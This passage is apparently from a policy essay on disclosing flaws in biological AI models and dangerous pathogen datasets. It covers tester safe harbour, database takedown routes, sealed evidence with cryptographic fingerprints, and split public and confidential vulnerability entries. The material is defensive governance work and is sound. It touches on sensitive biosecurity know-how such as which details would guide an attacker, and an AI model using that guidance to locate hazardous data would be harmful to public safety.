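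Testers who do get access will need protection if they set off the database's alarms. The proposed systems would react to sudden large downloads, unusual combinations of datasets and opened decoys, any of which an honest test could cause. In March 2023 GISAID temporarily suspended scientists who had published an analysis of samples from a market in Wuhan, saying that they had broken its terms, which they denied. A data custodian's safe harbour should therefore include both a promise not to sue over good-faith testing and a quick human review of suspended accounts. In return, testers who reached restricted data by accident would stop and report it, as they would with personal data.

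### Whom to tell about a dangerous dataset

A company can repair a hosted model for everyone who uses it, but no single owner can correct every copy of a public dataset. Laboratories usually deposit genetic sequences in one of three databases: GenBank in the United States, the European Nucleotide Archive or the DNA Data Bank of Japan. The three exchange records daily, other databases copy from them, and AI developers download whole collections. For example, Maiwald and colleagues built their training data from a 2021 release of a protein database, and deleting a record in 2026 would not have removed it from that release.

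The three databases have a joint policy of free and permanent access. The laboratory that submitted a record can correct it, and staff generally refer errors reported by other people to that laboratory. A database can also suppress a record, which hides it from ordinary searches but leaves it available to anyone who has its number, or it can withdraw the record entirely. In June 2020, NIH withdrew early coronavirus sequences from its archive of raw sequencing data at the request of the Chinese researchers who had submitted them. The biologist Jesse Bloom later recovered copies of the files from Google's cloud storage.

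These procedures suit records that are wrong or that their submitters want withdrawn. We can only infer how the databases would treat a warning that an accurate record is dangerous. Staff would probably forward the warning to the submitter and might suppress the record if the submitter agreed. If the submitter refused, the policy of permanent access would count against removal, and staff would probably ask their funders or a government agency for advice. A reporter shouldn't assume that anyone who handles the warning is an expert on biological weapons.

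A dedicated reporting route would make the outcome more predictable. Each database could name a security contact authorised to hide a record for a few days while specialists reviewed it. The contact would immediately alert the other two databases. The submitter could appeal, and the record would reappear automatically unless the reviewers found a specific danger. Without those limits, a scientist could use a false warning to delay a rival's work.

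Such a hold would help most in the first hours after release, when few copies exist. Acting before release would be better still, since GenBank lets submitters keep a record private until a chosen date or until they publish. After several years, removal does little to stop a determined attacker and may draw attention to the record. Reviewers should usually leave old, widely copied records in place and focus on stopping more dangerous additions, such as new measurements linked to them.

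Someone also has to warn AI developers about the dataset so that they can leave it out of their next training run. The warning should be confidential, because a public list of datasets to avoid would show an attacker what to collect. The Pathogen Data Board could send these warnings and give outsiders one address for their reports, as CERT/CC does for software. That would extend the board's proposed role of writing rules and reviewing experiments.

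### When a journal or funder wants the evidence deposited

Leading journals normally require scientists to deposit new genetic sequences in a public database before publication, so that others can check the work. Since January 2023, NIH has expected the researchers it funds to share as much of their data as is appropriate, though it accepts limits for ethical, legal or technical reasons. The July 2026 policy encourages more caution about sharing pathogen research. It suggests that safeguards in risk plans can include telling journals about a sensitive paper before submitting it, and that journals could review such papers more strictly.

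A scientist who reports a flaw may therefore have to publish the evidence to get credit but withhold it to avoid causing harm. Journals can make exceptions, as one did for the supposed new botulinum toxin in 2013. But if an exception is granted only at the end of a project, the author doesn't know until then whether the evidence can be withheld. Funders and journals could settle this earlier by accepting a confidential deposit in place of a public one for data at the higher levels.

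The simplest way to publish safely is to leave things out. Maiwald and colleagues judged that their central conclusion could be an information hazard, but published it because it showed a need for other safeguards. They withheld their trained models, the data they had sorted and the code for further training. But they described their methods in enough detail for others to reproduce the results, and took all their source data from public collections. An attacker with enough time and expertise could therefore recreate what they withheld. Withholding such material may be enough when the underlying data is already public, but it would be too little for a study whose danger lay in new measurements.

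Sealed evidence suits that kind of study better. The author gives the complete files to an independent custodian, as the Paraphrase Project did with IBBIS, and the journal's reviewers examine them there. The author can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters them. If the files are short, an attacker might guess their contents and check each guess against the code, so the author should add a long random string to the files before computing it.

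Sealing takes more work than redaction, because somebody has to store the files and judge requests for years. Readers also have to rely on the reviewers the custodian chooses. But in a dispute about whether a company repaired its model, a dated, sealed file would be much stronger evidence than a paper missing its central data.

### What a public entry gives away

Public records of flaws let customers and other developers learn about a problem without hearing from the person who found it. For a biological flaw, a helpful entry could name the dataset, the viral trait and the test that revealed the problem, but those details would also show an attacker where to look.

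The CVE system already allows some delay. An organisation can reserve a number for a vulnerability before publishing any details, which helps to establish when it knew about the problem. A published entry has to identify the affected product, describe the vulnerability and link to at least one public reference, but it doesn't have to include attack code. Even a carefully worded entry can be risky if it links to a blog post that contains everything the entry left out. A dangerous dataset might not qualify for a CVE number, since the system was designed for vulnerabilities in products.

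FLARE-AI's designers send incident databases only the public part of a report. A biological flaw could have two entries under the same number, one for everybody and one for vetted recipients:

| Item | Public entry | Confidential entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version, after the repair | Every affected version, from the first report |
| Flaw | "Safeguards fail to block some biological requests" | The method and the test questions |
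| Data | Nothing about the dataset or virus | The dataset, its record numbers and its custodian |
| Severity | The overall grade | The reasons for the grade |
| Evidence | The fingerprint of the sealed files | The name of the custodian and the rules for access |
| History | Dates of the report and the repair | The correspondence |

A developer reading the public entry couldn't tell whether its own model had the same flaw. The coordinator would have to warn the developers whose models were most likely to have it and let others apply for the confidential version. Small open-source projects could be refused that version, because they may have nobody whom a coordinator would accept as a vetted recipient. A named biologist could test such a project's model and tell the developers only whether it had the flaw.

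### Data that is already public

Bloomfield and colleagues propose controlling only newly created data. This is realistic, because nobody can take back data that people have already downloaded. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should post such data "where no one can track who downloads it". Much of the existing data is already posted that way. Maiwald and colleagues write that most of the data relevant to protein language models is in the public domain.

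The rule's protection would depend on how quickly new data replaces old. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 relevant datasets today and laboratories add 200 a year. After five years, the controls would cover half of the 2,000 datasets, but an attacker would still have the original 1,000. New data may matter more than its share of the total suggests. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a blog summary of the National Academies' report on AI in the life sciences, notes that good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Controlling new data would therefore offer substantial protection if the most dangerous abilities depend on measurements that nobody has yet made, but very little if sequences are enough.

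The boundary between old and new data is also unclear. An AI agent could match published sequences with traits described in old papers and produce a dataset that contains no new facts but is more useful than any of its sources. The Board should treat such a collection as new data, because otherwise anyone could avoid the rules by compiling data instead of running experiments. This rule would be hard to enforce, since someone compiling data needs no laboratory and may have no institution to check the classification.

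Another option is to control the tools that learn from the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the five data levels with the Nuclear Threat Initiative's January 2026 framework, under which developers of biological AI tools would set access to each tool according to its risk. Unlike the data levels, this managed access can cover tools trained on old data. It works best for hosted tools, because a developer can't take back a model that people have downloaded.

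Managed access also assumes that outsiders can't easily build the same tool themselves. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of how well coding agents can recreate a published tool from limited information. As agents get better at this, developers have to think more about what their papers reveal, as well as who can access their tools.

A developer that restricts its riskiest tools shuts out the people most likely to find their flaws, so independent testers would again need an exception. The data levels have the same drawback, but limiting them to new data makes reporting easier in one respect. Testers can still check a model against old public measurements without asking permission, though attackers can use the same measurements.
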